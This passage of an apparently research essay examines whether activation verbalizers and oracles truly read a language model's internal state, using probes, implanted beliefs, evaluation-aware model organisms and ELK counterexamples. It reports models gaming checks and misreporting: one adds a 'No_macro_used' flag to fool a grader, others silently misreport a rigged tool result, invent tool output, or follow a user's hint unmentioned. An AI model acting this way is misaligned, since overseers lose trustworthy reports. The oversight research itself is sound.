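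Some of Gemma's NLA explanations get the calculation wrong but still include Gemma's answer. In one problem, 12 scouts and 3 leaders each need 3 bottles of water, and Gemma answered 45. The explanation gave the calculation as "15 × 4 = 15" but listed 45 as a likely answer. Since 15 × 4 is 60, the verbalizer may have read 45 from the activation instead of calculating it from what it wrote. But it may also have recovered more of the problem than it put in the explanation, and worked out 45 itself.

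Simple probes show that a model's mistakes can be present in its activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on 800 three-digit sums, chosen so that it got about half of them wrong. In the last few layers, probes predicted the first digit of the model's output with about 92% accuracy. The first digit of the correct answer would have matched the model's only about half the time.

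Other probes recovered the correct first digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model was often wrong. So if a verbalizer gives the correct answer before the target model makes a mistake, it may have read a correct result that the model represented but didn't output, rather than computing the sum itself.

Sun and colleagues considered whether these probes might be doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, the probes recovered the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they recovered the result well only in much later layers. If the probes were adding, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. However, a small probe with a few hundred training examples may not be able to learn addition from noisy digits, which weakens this argument. The same check would work well for a verbalizer, because it can already add. A verbalizer that gives the answer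 from layer 5 is probably calculating it, while one that succeeds only in the later layers, where the result can be recovered, is more likely to be reading it.

An intermediate result can also be readable from a model's state even if the model doesn't use it to produce the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) studies two-step problems in which a model must find b before it can find a. When the model answered directly, a probe could read b just before the answer with up to 58% accuracy. If the model were using a stored b, replacing the whole state at the five positions between b's equation and the token before the answer should have changed the answer in a predictable way, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the token of one of the original numbers produced the predicted change in 88% to 90% of pairs. A verbalizer could therefore report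 b correctly from those five positions and still be misleading about how the model reached a.

Shalev Merin also proposes checking whether a probe reads a computed value or only copies of the inputs. The check compares the probe with one that receives the input digits directly. It works for a linear probe because such a probe can't do much with two separate digits. But a verbalizer can add the digits itself, so passing this check would not show that the target model had added them.

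### Using mistakes only the target model makes

A verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target model, as in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, so it may repeat the target model's mistakes when it redoes a calculation. Reporting the target model's wrong answer is therefore not enough to show that the verbalizer read it from the activations. The test has to use mistakes that the target model makes but the verbalizer does not make when it does the calculation itself.

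One way to get them is to fine-tune a copy of the target model until it makes different arithmetic errors, then use a verbalizer built from the original. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces many wrong digits in sums to carries that a model has lost or invented, so carry errors may be suitable. Suppose that, on 478 + 256, the original model loses the carry from the units and answers 724, while the fine-tuned copy loses the carry from the tens and answers 634. The verbalizer receives the copy's activations from just before the copy answers.

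| Verbalizer's answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 734 | It recovered the sum and added correctly, or read a correct result that the copy didn't output |
| 724 | It recovered the sum and made the original model's mistake |
| 634 | It read the copy's result |

The researchers would then give the verbalizer the original model's activations on the same sum and calculate:

effect of state = P(634 | copy's activations) − P(634 | original's activations)

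The text is identical in both runs, so a verbalizer that only recovered the arithmetic problem and solved it itself would score about 0. A human simulator would also score about 0, because a person would expect either model to answer 734.

The errors can't be too regular. If the copy always dropped the carry from the tens, the verbalizer might detect that rule in the activations, recover the two numbers, and work out the wrong answer itself. If the researchers trained the copy to give an arbitrary wrong answer to each sum, the copy would be recalling answers rather than calculating them, and the test would be another version of PersonaQA. Errors that depend on the digits in a complicated way would be a reasonable compromise. Running the verbalizer on different layers would be a further check, because a verbalizer that reads the result should fail at layers where probes can find the two numbers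 but not yet the copy's answer.

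## What happens when the text points to the wrong answer?

A target model's state can differ from what a reader would infer from the transcript because the model miscalculated. It can also differ because the context is misleading, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA.

This kind of test works only if researchers know the model's state from a source other than the transcript and the transcript would mislead a capable reader. In most published cases, a capable reader could have recognized that the transcript was misleading.

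### Models that answer falsely for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose used 12 datasets to fine-tune language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when it didn't. They then trained linear probes on prompts without Bob, where the model's knowledge and its output agree, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where the two conflict.

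The probes' outputs usually matched the truth, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. As an invented example, if the AUC were 0.95 without Bob and 0.35 with him, recovering 89% of the gap would raise it to 0.88. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) later repeated the experiments on recurrent models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of directly accessing earlier words.

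As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested a verbalizer on these models. Such a test would need to ask the verbalizer what the model is about to answer. Suppose a prompt that mentions Bob asks whether 7 + 5 = 12, and the model answers "no" even though it internally represents the equation as true. A verbalizer that reads the model's state should predict "no", while a text inverter or a human simulator should wrongly predict "yes". Asking what the model represents as true wouldn't distinguish them, because text inverters and human simulators can do the addition themselves. The verbalizer would also have to start from the original model, because a copy of the fine-tuned one may have learned the rule about Bob.

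### Implanted false facts

Researchers can also train a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, then ask the verbalizer what the model believes. The verbalizer should give the false claim if it reads the model's internal state, and the ordinary answer if it reads only the input text. This would test reports of belief, which are hard to test with the Bob models.

But the model has to believe the claim, not just repeat it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this partly by having models rate how realistic the training documents looked. The original model rated most of them highly synthetic. After training, models rated documents about the false claims they had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and sometimes as more realistic than ordinary web text. This suggests they believed the claims to some degree. If some doubt remained, though, a verbalizer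 that reported it would be right about the model's state but wrong according to a simple answer key.

No published study seems to have run this test on a verbalizer either. The nearest work applies verbalizers to fine-tuned models but doesn't use misleading text. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), an activation oracle describes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and a reference model's on 20 prompts. A language model then uses the descriptions to guess which quirk fine-tuning introduced. This can show that the training left a readable trace, but not whether the oracle's description would match the trace or the text if the two disagreed.

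### Following a hint without mentioning it

The researchers who ran the missing-information test also studied sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to please the user. They collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched its answer when the user expressed a preference. From these they made a set of ten prompts with the user's preference and ten without. Qwen consistently answered A without the preference and B with it, and in its reasoning it justified B without mentioning the preference. The researchers asked the oracle questions such as whether the user had influenced the answer.

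The oracle showed little signal at most positions. Its AUC was 0.60 with activations from the whole reply, compared with 0.77 for a probe scored on its own training data. With only 20 prompts and one score for each, the 95% interval for the oracle's AUC would run from about 0.35 to 0.85.

Bauer and colleagues reply that near-chance results on this kind of task are largely a scoring problem, and point to their own sycophancy test, where an accuracy of 0.50 hid an AUC of 0.83. But the first team had already reported AUCs. A general bias towards "No" doesn't lower an AUC calculated from probabilities. It can lower one calculated only from yes-or-no answers, for which

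AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

This is 0.5 for an oracle that always answers "No". If the first team used probabilities, the difference between 0.60 and 0.83 must have another cause, such as the choice of prompts, the model or chance. With so few prompts, the interval around 0.60 includes 0.83.

Neither figure is good evidence about state reading, because the full transcript isn't misleading. Qwen's reasoning leaves out the hint, but the hint is in the prompt, so a method that reads only the text could sort the examples by checking whether the user had stated a preference. Someone who knew the pattern could even sort them from the reply alone, since Qwen argued for B in all the examples with a hint and for A in all the others. The oracle had no way to learn this pattern, but a probe trained on the labels could have.

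Bazzani and Mossing avoid this problem by putting a misleading hint in every transcript. Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. They keep the cases where Qwen gets the last question wrong, then remove the hint to see whether its answer changes. A judge uses the NLA's explanation of the last square to decide whether the hint caused the wrong answer. The judge can no longer succeed just by spotting the hint, although a reader might still beat chance by guessing that Qwen would have got the easier questions right without it.

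Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar setup, but they asked whether the squares in a transcript marked correct options, which is a fact about the text. Longer training didn't help with the harder question, and neither did giving the NLA more layers, information from earlier positions and a reward for accurate claims, although these changes improved most of Bazzani and Mossing's other scores.

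### A rigged calculator

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an audit of Opus 4.6 in which the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that number instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where Opus misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

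A reader with access only to the text could have given the same description by doing the sum. It would have 491 from the start and could spot the conflict when the tool returned 492. It would have no reason to mention deception until Opus wrote 491 as the tool's result, which matches when the description mentioned it. The transcript would mislead such a reader only if it trusted the tool's answer.

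The researchers checked the account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and the precomputed answer influenced the output more than the tool's answer did. This is good evidence that the NLA's account was true. But a correct guess from the text would have passed the same check, so the graphs don't show whether the verbalizer got its account from the activations or from the text.

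A problem that Opus gets wrong without the tool would make a better test. Suppose Opus internally computes 481, the tool correctly returns 491, and Opus reports 491. Nothing in the text would look unusual. If the explanations mentioned 481 before the tool call, text inversion could not easily account for it, provided the verbalizer didn't make the same mistake when doing the sum itself.

Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test also uses a broken tool, which Qwen3-8B needs to look up a fact or check a status. They keep the cases where Qwen invents a result without saying so, and check whether the NLA's explanations contain phrases such as "mock license records". The invented passage looks genuine on its own, but the broken tool is part of the earlier context, and attention could carry that information forward.

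The explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention at every point in the invented passage. Averaging activations over a longer stretch made a mention more likely, until the stretch extended beyond the passage. This pattern could reflect a lasting representation in Qwen that it is making things up, or a lasting trace of the tool's failure. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare NLAs. A useful control would be a working tool that returns exactly the record Qwen had invented, so that Qwen could give the same reply word for word without making anything up.

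### Rewards that the model doesn't mention

In the reward experiment, the system prompt rewards even numbers and the user asks for an odd one. Opus usually gives an even number and never mentions the reward. According to the NLA's explanations, Opus knows that even numbers earn the reward, suspects an alignment evaluation, and is still considering both even and odd numbers.

A reader could easily guess all of this from the text, because the formula is in the prompt, it conflicts with the request, and the combination looks like a test. The reader would mainly be unsure which kind of number Opus will choose, and the explanations don't settle that either.

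Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus's choice depends even on small numerical differences in how the computer runs the model, which could make this experiment more informative. The same prompt might lead to an even number on one system and an odd number on another, but a text reader would have to give the same description both times. If the NLA's explanations just before the answer predicted which number would follow, the NLA would have to be reading the state. However, the two runs may differ noticeably only in layers after the one the NLA reads, which would leave it no difference to detect.

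A similar case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. Although the variable would fool a careless reader, someone who read the script carefully would find the macro and probably conclude that the variable was there to fool whoever checked the work.

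The text is more misleading in another of Anthropic's cases. Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave 48, the wrong answer, to a maths problem, although its written calculations kept arriving at 24. The researchers had suspected that it memorized an incorrect answer during training. A verbalizer that read only the text would predict 24, at least until Opus first wrote 48, so an explanation that mentioned 48 before then would be strong evidence that the verbalizer was reading Opus's internal state. But a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the same model might have memorized the wrong answer too.

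### Replying in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

The Russian example is better evidence of state reading than the calculator or reward examples, because most readers would expect a reply in English. The user mentions vodka, but the explanations refer to Russian before that word appears, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language.

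A very good reader might still have guessed this from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Opus was reacting to subtle, spurious cues that the user wasn't a native speaker, and a text inverter could pick up the same cues. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Opus 4.8 did well at identifying writers' native languages from their English essays, so a strong model can infer a lot from such cues.

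The verbalizer may also have learned the faulty association. Anthropic typically trains its NLAs from an early version of the Claude model being studied. If that version was trained on the faulty data, the verbalizer could recover the English prompt and associate it with Russian, as Opus did. To check this, researchers could build an NLA from a model that was never trained on the data and give it the affected model's activations. They would also test whether the clean model could predict the reply's language from the text so far. If the NLA mentioned Russian but the clean model couldn't predict it, text inversion would be an unlikely explanation.

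The references to Russian persist, but that helps less than it seems to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs across tokens, because they found that recurring claims about the text were more often true. Bauer and colleagues use a similar method with oracles, sampling ten answers and keeping a result only if at least eight agree. On a secret-word task, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Both methods remove random inventions but would not remove a mistaken inference from misleading text, because the verbalizer would probably make the same inference each time.

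### A model trained to flag evaluations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no independent record of what Opus 4.6 believed when they measured its evaluation awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a model that marks its answer with a section sign (§) when it recognizes an evaluation, which serves as a substitute for that record. The model's training discourages it from mentioning the evaluation in words.

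Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a company whose X100 models add the sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model on examples of its own reasoning, from which another model had removed remarks about evaluations and the sign. In the main tests, the system prompt tells the model that it is an X100.

The sign appears far more often when the model has reason to think it is in an evaluation. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. Even after the training, 17% of the model's reasoning on MMLU still included a remark that the question looked like a test.

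Donnelly and colleagues built an activation oracle from the original Qwen3.5-27B, which had not been trained on the invented documents. They gave it single activations from before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The table gives the AUC for predicting the sign from the oracle's answers at the last token before the model's reasoning. It also includes the Jacobian Lens, a method that estimates which words an activation pushes the model towards.

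| Prompts | Activation oracle | Same model, no oracle training | Best linear probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench (requests with added evaluation cues) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Triggers (agent tasks that hint at a test) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
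| Median | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable. Even the oracle's 0.63 is inflated, because they chose the best of 18 combinations of question and layer by their scores on these same benchmarks. When its best combination was chosen the same way, the model without oracle training reached 0.58. It scored 0.36 on the oracle's best combination, but an AUC that far below 0.5 means its answers were informative but tended to be reversed. Flipping them would give 0.64, about the same as the oracle. Oracle training may therefore have done more to correct the direction of the answers than to extract new information.

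However, this is a poor test of text inversion because the text mostly isn't misleading. The model reacts mainly to cues that a prompt is a test question, which other readers can see too. The original Qwen's written remarks about test questions have a moderate rank correlation of 0.42 with the section sign. On BBH, whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. An oracle that recovered the prompt and judged how much it resembled an exam might have scored reasonably well, so this oracle's low scores don't suggest that it was a good text inverter either.

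In another, more misleading condition of the experiment, the system prompt states that the model is in deployment, but the sign still appears in 98.3% of answers to MMLU questions. A reader who believed the statement would answer "deployment", while the model is signalling an evaluation. The published AUCs can't show whether the oracle follows the statement or the model's signal, because they compare prompts that share the same system prompt. If the statement pushed all the oracle's scores towards "deployment" by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change. Comparing the average scores with and without the statement would reveal such a shift.

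Results from other models are mixed. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026), Bai compared verbalizers with asking the model directly whether it was in an evaluation. On three sets of evaluation prompts, an oracle and an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B detected awareness less than 5% of the time, and direct questions detected it more often. Direct questions also did better than the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for Gemma-2-9B, but their oracle for Qwen3-8B did better than direct questions. All the prompts came from evaluations, so a method that was simply more likely to answer "evaluation" would look more successful.

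Bai also found an oracle that had based its answer on its own prompt rather than on the text the target model had read. Its output cited the "structured format" and the mention of a specific layer as signs of a controlled environment. Both features came from the oracle's prompt, which names a layer and contains a row of placeholders. Bai's team had trained this oracle only on their own narrow task, and the released oracles didn't make this mistake.

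### Checking that the text misleads

A context is misleading enough only if it fools a text reader as capable as the verbalizer, not just a smaller model or a person who skims the transcript. The rigged calculator might fool an auditor who trusts the tool, but the verbalizer is a copy of Opus and can do the arithmetic itself.

Researchers can check this by giving the reader the whole transcript and the same question. The reader should be a model of the same size with similar training on questions, but without the target model's special training. Its accuracy should be well below chance, because accuracy at chance would suggest only that the reader is unsure, not that the text points it to the wrong answer. If the reader gets 10% of the items right and the verbalizer gets 80%, then at least 70% of the items are ones that the verbalizer gets right and the reader gets wrong. Recovering the text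 and reasoning about it as well as the reader does wouldn't explain those correct answers.

The Bob models could meet these conditions with little extra work. Researchers would ask the verbalizer what the model is about to answer, using equal numbers of true and false statements. A reader who didn't know about Bob would expect correct answers and be wrong on nearly every prompt that mentions him. The researchers would also need prompts with other names, since a verbalizer that always predicted a wrong answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

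## Which tests could expose a verbalizer that simulates a human reader?

When a verbalizer gives a wrong answer on a test with misleading text, the error often shows what it relied on. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because several kinds of verbalizer could have produced it. To see which of them each test rules out, take one item from each design:

- Same words: the target model reads the pool problem without the pool's width and notices the gap. The verbalizer receives only the activations over "No, because it's a" and has to answer whether anything is missing.
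- Patched queries: the prompt gives Anna the red key and Ben the blue one, then breaks off at "Anna's key is". Patched attention queries make the model answer "blue", and the verbalizer has to predict the colour.
- Wrong sum: a fine-tuned copy of the model is about to answer 634 to 478 + 256, and the verbalizer has to predict the number.
- Implanted belief: in this invented example, researchers have trained the target model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The verbalizer has to name the city where the model places the tower.
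- Planted flaw: the target model reads a program with a flaw that most reviewers would miss, and recognizes it. The verbalizer has to answer whether the model considers the program safe.

The table shows how seven candidates would answer, assuming each works perfectly and the activations contain the relevant state. The full-context inverter recovers everything the target model has read and reasons about it as an ordinary reader would. The capable text reasoner recovers the same text but reasons about it better than people do. The checkable-only translator reports the target model's state when people can check the answer, and otherwise gives the answer a person would believe.

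| Candidate | Same words | Patched queries | Wrong sum | Implanted belief | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge only | Same answer with or without the gap | A guess | A guess | Paris | A guess |
| Nearby-text inverter | Same answer with or without the gap | A guess | A guess | Paris | A guess |
| Full-context inverter | Missing | Red | 734 | Paris | Safe |
| Capable text reasoner | Missing | Red | 734 | Paris | Flawed |
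| Human simulator | Missing | Red | 734 | Paris | Safe |
| Checkable-only translator | Missing | Blue | 634 | Rome | Flawed |
| Direct translator | Missing | Blue | 634 | Rome | Flawed |

The human simulator passes the same-words test because anyone who reads the incomplete problem can see the gap. It fails the planted-flaw test, but the capable text reasoner passes by finding the flaw in the program. The patched queries, the wrong sum and the implanted belief are stricter tests because, apart from lucky guesses, a candidate can't pass them by reading the text or knowing what people believe.

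The full-context inverter and the human simulator give the same answers throughout, although only the inverter would improve with better reasoning. To distinguish them, researchers could record which flaws the verbalizer misses over many programs, and compare these with the flaws missed by human reviewers and by a copy of the verbalizer that reads the programs as text. The verbalizer's errors should resemble the reviewers' if it simulates a human and the copy's if it is an inverter.

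No test in the table separates the checkable-only translator from the direct translator, because every test needs an answer key and so uses only items that somebody can check. Suppose a direct translator would pass a test with probability 0.8 and a human simulator with probability 0.05. A pass then multiplies the odds of a direct translator over a human simulator by 0.8/0.05 = 16. A checkable-only translator would also pass with probability 0.8, so a pass leaves the odds between it and a direct translator unchanged (0.8/0.8 = 1).

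### Three conditions for a convincing test

Researchers need to know the target model's state independently of the verbalizer and the transcript. Šekrst and Geld compare this with a psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and many participants then explained why they had chosen the face they were now shown. The explanations sounded normal, and the experimenters could tell that the explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

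Audits of production models usually lack such a record. Bazzani and Mossing mention that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs turned up cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Nobody had planted that reasoning, so there was no known answer to check the NLAs against. Šekrst and Geld note that for hidden objectives, the only available ground truth is what researchers have planted in a model organism.

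A person who reads the text also has to be wrong, and preferably confident. Denamganaï gives a formal version of part of this condition. Let π be a forward pass, including the weights, the input and the computation, and let X(π) be what a monitor gets to see of it. The monitor's input settles a claim only if the claim is true of every forward pass that would have looked the same:

A_X(x) = the claims true of every π′ with X(π′) = x

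A monitor that is given both the activations and the transcript can do better than one given only the transcript on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. The Eiffel Tower belief is such a claim, because an ordinary model and the fine-tuned one could be given the same sentence. But a good enough reader can tell from a program alone whether it has a flaw, even if reviewers miss it. Denamganaï's own experiment used only claims that the conversation settles, and he notes that it couldn't have shown an advantage for reading activations.

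The verbalizer also has to respond to the test as it would in ordinary use. This condition fails if the test items have a feature that affects its answers and is absent from real audits, even if the verbalizer doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

| Design | How researchers know the state | Would a reader of the text be wrong? | How the test differs from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Only from the model's later behaviour | No | The fragment may come from another transcript |
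| Patched queries | From the output after the patch | Yes | The patch alters the activations partway through a run |
| Wrong sum | From the output | Yes | The model has had training in making errors |
| Implanted belief | They chose the belief and can question the model about it | Yes | The model has read many documents about one claim |
| Planted flaw | Only from signs that the model noticed | Only if the model is the better reader | Someone wrote the program to deceive |

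Implanted beliefs do best on the first two questions. A patched answer or a wrong sum reveals the model's state only because it reaches the output moments later, and auditors mostly care about states that never reach the output. Researchers can implant a belief about almost anything, so they can pick a claim that no reader would guess. They then have to confirm the belief through the model's behaviour in other conversations, since a model may repeat a claim that it only half believes. Among published tests, the shuffled biographies that Li and colleagues used come closest to this design. Their trained verbalizer mostly failed, giving the countries that people's names suggested.

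But no design guarantees that the verbalizer behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, and implanted beliefs have an obvious weakness here because fine-tuning leaves traces. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect the subject of a model's fine-tuning even when the prompt only asked for an unrelated joke. Training on thousands of documents about one claim may also make that belief unusually prominent in the activations, so a verbalizer could read it and still miss a belief that the model learned from three web pages.

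In the secret-word study by Bersia and Gaintseva, an oracle trained on the original model read the hidden word well, while one trained on a model that already hid the word learned to ignore it. Most tests train the verbalizer on the original model, but an auditor who trains one on a production model with an unknown secret is training on a model that already hides something.

Researchers can reduce the difference but not remove it. They could train control models on equally many documents about true claims, or vary the number of documents and see whether performance falls as the belief weakens. They could also look for false beliefs that models acquired by accident and trace them to errors in the training data. Such cases would be closer to ordinary use, but they are rare and hard to find.

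### The Alignment Research Center's counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues considered something like the planted-flaw test as a way to train a reporter. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another who is watching. The operator knows the trick and supplies the labels, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets some answers wrong.

Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A direct translator would report the tampering, but so would a reporter that checked all hundred. This second reporter would still use human concepts to reason from the footage and the actions. If an AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no person knew, the reporter would miss the tampering and answer that the diamond was safe.

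In the table's terms, a verbalizer that simulates a human reader is a capable text reasoner restricted to ideas that people have. Unlike the planted flaw, an implanted belief can expose it, because reasoning about the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" can't lead to Rome. Implanted beliefs are therefore an improvement on tests that depend on one person outwitting another.

A mixture of translation and simulation is harder to expose. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and sorted most of them by the counterexample that defeated them. One proposal was to train a series of reporters for increasingly complex predictors, in the hope that a reporter that started out honest would stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of representing the world alongside its old one. Adding human simulation for the new part may be simpler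 than learning to translate it. In that case, the reporter would translate knowledge stored in the old representation and simulate a person for the rest.

A verbalizer might translate facts of the kind that fine-tuning on documents can implant, but fall back on a plausible human answer for states that are hard to put into words. In practice it would be a checkable-only translator, even though it wouldn't need to work out what people can check. It would pass tests with implanted facts and fail in the cases where auditors have no other source of information.

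The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a related hope, that covert tampering resembles visible tampering closely enough for a reporter to recognize both, and argues that it can fail. Work with model organisms similarly depends on planted secrets resembling the ones researchers worry about.

Researchers could also look for the human simulator inside the verbalizer. A verbalizer that predicts what people would believe must contain some model of how people reason. Researchers could train a second model on the verbalizer's internal activations and measure how easily it learns to predict human judgements. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which does the same reasoning in a scrambled form that other models can't easily reuse. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state, even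 the scrambled simulator could be simpler than a direct translator, and training could still favour it.

Finding a model of human reasoning inside a verbalizer also wouldn't show that the verbalizer uses it to answer. Every large language model has learned a great deal about what people believe, so even a direct translator built from one would contain such a model.

These counterexamples show that failures are possible, but not that they are likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they find one coherent case in which it fails, because they want methods that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people. There is no evidence that any current verbalizer is an obfuscated human simulator. The counterexamples also tend to assume that translation is more complicated than simulation, which may be false when the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model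 and so already has most of the machinery for using those activations. Known failures, such as guessing a country from a name, are much cruder than those the Alignment Research Center considered.

### Almost any answers can come out true

Even if researchers could guarantee that a verbalizer only translates the target model's internal states into words, they would still have to know that it uses the right mapping from states to words. Training finds a mapping under which the labels are true, and many mappings may meet that condition.

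In the vault example, the predictor might have one internal state for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person watching would think the diamond is there". The two states occur together in every training case, so a translator could use the words "the diamond is there" to report the second state. That translator would be a human simulator, even though each of its answers would be a true report of the predictor's state, given what it uses the words to mean.

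A linear probe on an activation of d numbers has d weights and a constant, which is enough to fit any pattern of yes-or-no labels on up to d + 1 activations in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments). For activations of 4,096 numbers, a common size in small models, a probe can therefore fit 4,097 random yes-or-no labels. A verbalizer has billions of weights and far more freedom to fit arbitrary labels.

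Testing on new cases rules out most of these interpretations, because a probe fitted to coin flips does no better than chance on new flips. It doesn't rule out an interpretation based on what people would believe, since human beliefs follow regular patterns and this interpretation therefore carries over to new cases just as the intended one does. Only conflict items, where the two interpretations predict different answers, can distinguish them.

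The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that simulates a person but would still pass an intervention test. The test assumes that if a state really means the diamond is there, changing it should change the predictor's other conclusions in sensible ways, and the reporter's answers should change with them. The reporter passes by monitoring one part of the predictor's computation. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered it, the reporter interprets the alteration as a supposition, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a person who has been told to suppose that.

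A verbalizer could do something similar without being designed to. When researchers add a vector for "undergoing testing", a verbalizer may decode the vector and then write what a person would expect of a model under test. In the example with the keys, it might detect that the query now points to Ben and answer "blue", as would anyone told to look up Ben's key. A patching test is therefore more convincing if the patch has effects that a person who knew about it would not predict, and the verbalizer's answer matches what the model then does.

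### When the test becomes a training target

A test that can expose a bad verbalizer can also be used for training. Bauer and colleagues tried this with the swap test, in which the oracle's answer should change when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. They used reinforcement learning with a rubric that also rewarded answers that were specific and insightful, followed instructions and weren't obviously wrong.

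Some evaluation scores rose and others fell, and the researchers weren't confident that the resulting oracle was more useful. An earlier attempt with a different training method often collapsed into repetitive output. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty to the language model that judged the answers, which couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric. Because the rubric combined five criteria, the experiment doesn't show what effect rewarding performance on the swap test alone would have.

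The Alignment Research Center had already described how a reward for sensitivity to the predictor's state could fail. A reporter can use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers vary with the state but don't describe it.

Such a reporter could even earn more reward than a direct translator, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reporter knows 20 plausible reasons why a model might hesitate and uses the activation to pick one arbitrarily. After a swap, its answer changes with probability 1 − 1/20 = 95%. A direct translator's answer changes only when the model's reason has changed. If that happens in 60% of swaps, the direct translator earns less reward. The rubric's requirement that answers not be obviously wrong wouldn't help much, since it only restricts the reporter to reasons that fit the text.

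A safer reward would compare each answer with the state it should describe, which someone would have to supply. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to NLA training that rewards explanations that distinguish a true account of an activation from similar false ones. This addresses a gap, because the reconstruction loss never compares accounts with each other. But if the true accounts come from the transcript, the new term would reward recovering the text accurately.

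Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence of this side effect. For the last 50 steps of training, they had a language model reward verifiably true claims in the explanations and penalize verifiably false ones. Claims about the text became much more accurate, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added by steering. Those concepts appear nowhere in the text, so this is what you'd expect if the reward had shifted the NLA towards the text. The researchers saw no other clear losses. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which helps avoid checkable mistakes.

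Training on implanted beliefs would have a similar drawback. Bauer and colleagues want oracles trained directly on activations from fine-tuned models, which would probably make them better at reading such models. But a high score on more models of the same kind would no longer be much evidence that the oracles can read unfamiliar ones. Researchers would need to test the oracles on held-out models that acquired their beliefs in a different way, not just models with different beliefs.

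### The case for optimism

Verbalizers, and NLAs in particular, may avoid simulating a human reader. The strongest reason to think so is that after the warm start, an NLA is rewarded for reconstructing the activation, without reference to human answers or beliefs. If the target model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and the activation contains that belief, mentioning Rome should help reconstruct the activation more than mentioning Paris. On conflict items, this reward would then push an NLA towards the model's actual belief, whereas training on human labels pushes the other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA may for this reason report honestly even when the target model would not.

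Claude's guesses from the warm start still affect the later training, however. Besides rewarding good reconstruction, it penalizes the verbalizer for moving away from its warm-started version. If V is the verbalizer and V₀ the warm-started version, training maximizes roughly

average reconstruction reward − β · KL(V ‖ V₀)

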